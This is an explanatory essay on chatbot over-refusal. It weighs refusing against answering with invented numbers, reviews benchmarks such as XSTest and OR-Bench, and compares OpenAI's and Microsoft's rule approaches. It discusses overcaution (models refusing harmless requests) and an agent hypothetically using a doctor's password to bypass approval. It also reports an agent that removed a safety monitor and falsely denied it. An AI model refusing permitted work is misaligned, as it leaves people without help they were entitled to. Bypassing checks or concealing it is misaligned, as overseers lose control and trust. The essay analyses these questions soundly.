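If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the conversation is evidence that a lawyer can show a jury to argue that the advice led to a death. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT.

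A refusal also leaves a record, but the harm happens later and elsewhere. Suppose a woman asks about chest pain, is advised to consult a professional, and goes to bed as a heart attack begins. To hold the developer responsible, her family would have to show what a good answer would have said, that she would have acted on it, and that the company owed her an answer, which it usually doesn't. Developers, like doctors who order an extra scan to avoid blame, have most to fear from errors that someone can trace back to them.

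Whether chatbots become too cautious depends partly on whether that fear outweighs the risk of losing annoyed users to a competitor.

### When refusing is safer

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can take a certain painkiller with their blood pressure medicine. If it refuses, 700 of them ask a pharmacist and get the right answer. The other 300 guess, and 60 of those take a combination that harms them. If the chatbot answers, everyone follows its advice, and each dangerously wrong answer harms one person. (All these numbers are invented.)

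| Dangerously wrong answers | People harmed if it answers | People harmed if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 60 |
| 6% | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 |

Refusing becomes the safer choice when

chatbot's error rate > r / k

where r is the share of refused people who come to harm, and k is how many times worse a wrong answer is than a wrong guess. Here r is 6% and k is 1, so the threshold is 6%. If people who trust the chatbot ignore early warning signs and end up twice as badly hurt, the threshold drops to 3%.

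Whether the chatbot should answer also depends on who is asking. In a village with no pharmacy, 900 people might guess instead of 300. At the same rate of bad guesses, 180 would be harmed, and the chatbot should answer unless it is wrong more than 18% of the time. A nurse with a pharmacist down the hall loses almost nothing from a refusal, so a single policy will be too cautious for some users and too permissive for others.

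At an error rate of 2%, answering harms 20 people and refusing harms 60. The 20 could show a court a transcript of the wrong answer, but the 60 would have little evidence that the refusal harmed them. A developer that counted only the harm it could be blamed for would therefore refuse at any error rate above zero. The chatbot could do better than either answering everyone or refusing everyone by, for example, naming the dangerous combinations and telling anyone who is unsure to call a pharmacist.

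### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure overcaution by asking a model harmless questions that look dangerous, along with dangerous ones, and counting how often it refuses each kind. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, popularized this approach with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, and dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases.

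OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, expanded the idea to 80,000 harmless prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

Later tests add conversations, which can reveal refusals that single-question tests would miss. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for example, includes a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses another safe one.

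Some researchers combine both kinds of refusal into one number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful requests the model refuses) and precision (the share of its refusals that were for harmful requests). If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, its recall is 95%, its precision is 76% and its F1 score is 0.84. If the test had 1,000 harmless requests and the refusal rates stayed the same, the score would drop to 0.38. Real users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so a model can score well on a balanced test and still refuse many harmless requests in practice.

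### Do both kinds of refusal still rise together?

Smaller open models often withhold help that people need. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject toxic prompts can also make it reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares training methods on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One existing method, R2D, made the models refuse many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. The paper's own method did better on the two measures combined, though it still refused a noticeable number of harmless requests in some settings.

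The largest developers seem to have further weakened the link between caution and withholding help. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge a risky request and then either comply or refuse. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a new method that scored the answer instead, penalising dangerous content and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness. In Anthropic's tests the following month, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02% of harmless requests, down from 0.15% for Sonnet 4, and handled harmful requests safely slightly more often.

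A rate as low as 0.02% suggests that those harmless requests had become too easy to reveal much. Over-refusal is more likely near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. On a deliberately difficult test, for example, most of the alarms raised by OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor were false. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together, across several benchmarks and model families. This is sensible because a developer can easily improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

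### Was the withheld help any good?

A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answer the person would otherwise have received. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that quality in legal research tools, using about 200 questions. Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers 65% of the time and false information 17% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI withheld much more help, with more than 60% of its responses incomplete, a category that includes refusals, but it gave false information just as often. Part of the reason it withheld more is that it drew on a smaller library, so some of its refusals correctly reported that it had found nothing.

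McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. For the questions in between, the chatbots' willingness to answer didn't correspond to the clinicians' ratings. Gemini was much less likely to answer than the other two. The study didn't follow anyone in distress, so it can't show whether Gemini's caution protected people or left them without help.

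Chatbots that answer medical questions may not help the people who ask them. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. But people using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion.

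The break-even formula should therefore use the user's error rate after the conversation, which may be much higher than the model's error rate on a test. This experiment suggests those users would have lost little if the chatbots had refused to help. But the chatbots dated from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might help people more.

### The disappearing disclaimer

Medical disclaimers have become less common in AI models' answers, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main influence on chatbots. Such fear should have made disclaimers more common, since they cost developers almost nothing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the answers for phrases warning that the model was no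 substitute for a professional. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images.

Developers may have cut warnings to compete for users, who dislike repetitive ones. They may also have thought that more accurate models needed fewer warnings, or relied on a permanent notice elsewhere in the app, which a search of the answers would miss. Whatever the reason, liability hasn't made chatbots steadily more cautious in every respect.

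Sharma and colleagues want developers to bring disclaimers back and adapt them to each case, but they didn't test whether the missing warnings hurt anyone. A disclaimer withholds much less help than a refusal because the user still gets the answer, but people may stop reading disclaimers that appear under every answer. A specific warning, such as which symptom means you should call an ambulance, is likely to be more useful.

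### Judgment or firm limits?

Companies can also try to reduce over-refusal by rewriting the rules they give their models. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version was supposed to be "comprehensive, fully covering all the reasons" for refusing a request. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

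OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, a model might suggest that a user could regret an angry email but should leave the decision to the user.

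The change is smaller than it first appears. Most of what OpenAI removed was detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the absolute limits unchanged and the overall philosophy similar. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

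Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, put more weight on firm limits. THE Journal reported that under the draft a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Models also must not resist being shut down or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft's overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, and it cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as proof that "there's no time to waste".

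Suppose an AI agent is booking an urgent hospital appointment, and the system requires a doctor's approval. The agent could use the doctor's password to approve the booking itself. Under Microsoft's rule it must stop, and the patient may lose the appointment. But the rule lets the hospital rely on the approval step, which it couldn't do if agents skipped the step whenever they were confident. If the agent immediately reports the problem, a person can call the doctor, and the patient loses much less.

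OpenAI's agent should also stop. Mowshowitz points to a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The companies differ more over requests that no rule clearly covers. Judgment should help with these requests if a model can recognise that a question is harmless even though it contains an alarming word. Firm limits don't depend on the model having good judgment, and outsiders can more easily tell whether it broke them.

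Neither approach has a record of results yet. Woollacott says Microsoft isn't training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. It adds that, a week earlier, the company had disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and falsely denied it.

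### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Caution can keep a whole product from people, as well as a single answer. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the research institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, allowing them earlier nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers save some lives straight away, and driving more miles helps developers improve them.

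Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports the company's claim that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. For all crashes causing injury, the reduction was 82%, or 841 crashes, according to *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

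The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found a similar but smaller difference using data from about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco.

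Both comparisons have limits. Companies with driverless fleets must report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never report theirs. Carscoops infers that Waymo's cars are probably even safer than the figures indicate, but that follows only if the human figures leave out unreported crashes. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

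*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the IIHS considers the data promising but narrow, and that a trade group for insurers wants claims data on crash frequency, severity, causes and repair costs. The results also come from one company in cities it chose. A rival with worse software could cause more crashes than human drivers do, and a rule that kept that company off the road would save lives.

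The figures still suggest that banning Waymo's cars from these cities would have led to hundreds more injury crashes, assuming its passengers would otherwise have gone by car. They don't show that caution was a mistake. Waymo tested for years with people behind the wheel before it carried passengers without them, and that may be one reason its record is good.

### The case for caution

An early failure can also delay a safer version of the same technology. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California regulators suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because they believed the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December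 2024.

Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and self-driving cars could replace them all. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers now and will be 90% safer in ten years. Starting now saves 4,000 lives a year, or 40,000 before the better cars arrive. The better cars will save 36,000 a year, so if early crashes cause a backlash that delays them by just over 13 months, the delay cancels the whole benefit of starting early.

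The evidence is mixed on whether a backlash would last that long. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. But Waymo kept expanding after that crash and after Cruise's.

Caution is easiest to justify when a rare mistake could kill many people. Suppose one in every 100 million requests for a certain kind of biological information comes from someone who would use the answer to kill 100,000 people. Answering 1,000 such requests would then cause one death on average. If each refusal means an honest researcher has to spend an extra hour in the library, refusing all of them would take up about 1,000 hours of researchers' time for each life saved, which most people would accept.

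That calculation assumes the attacker has no other source. If he could find the same information elsewhere 99% of the time, the loss rises to 100,000 hours per life saved, or about 50 working years, including time lost by people developing vaccines.
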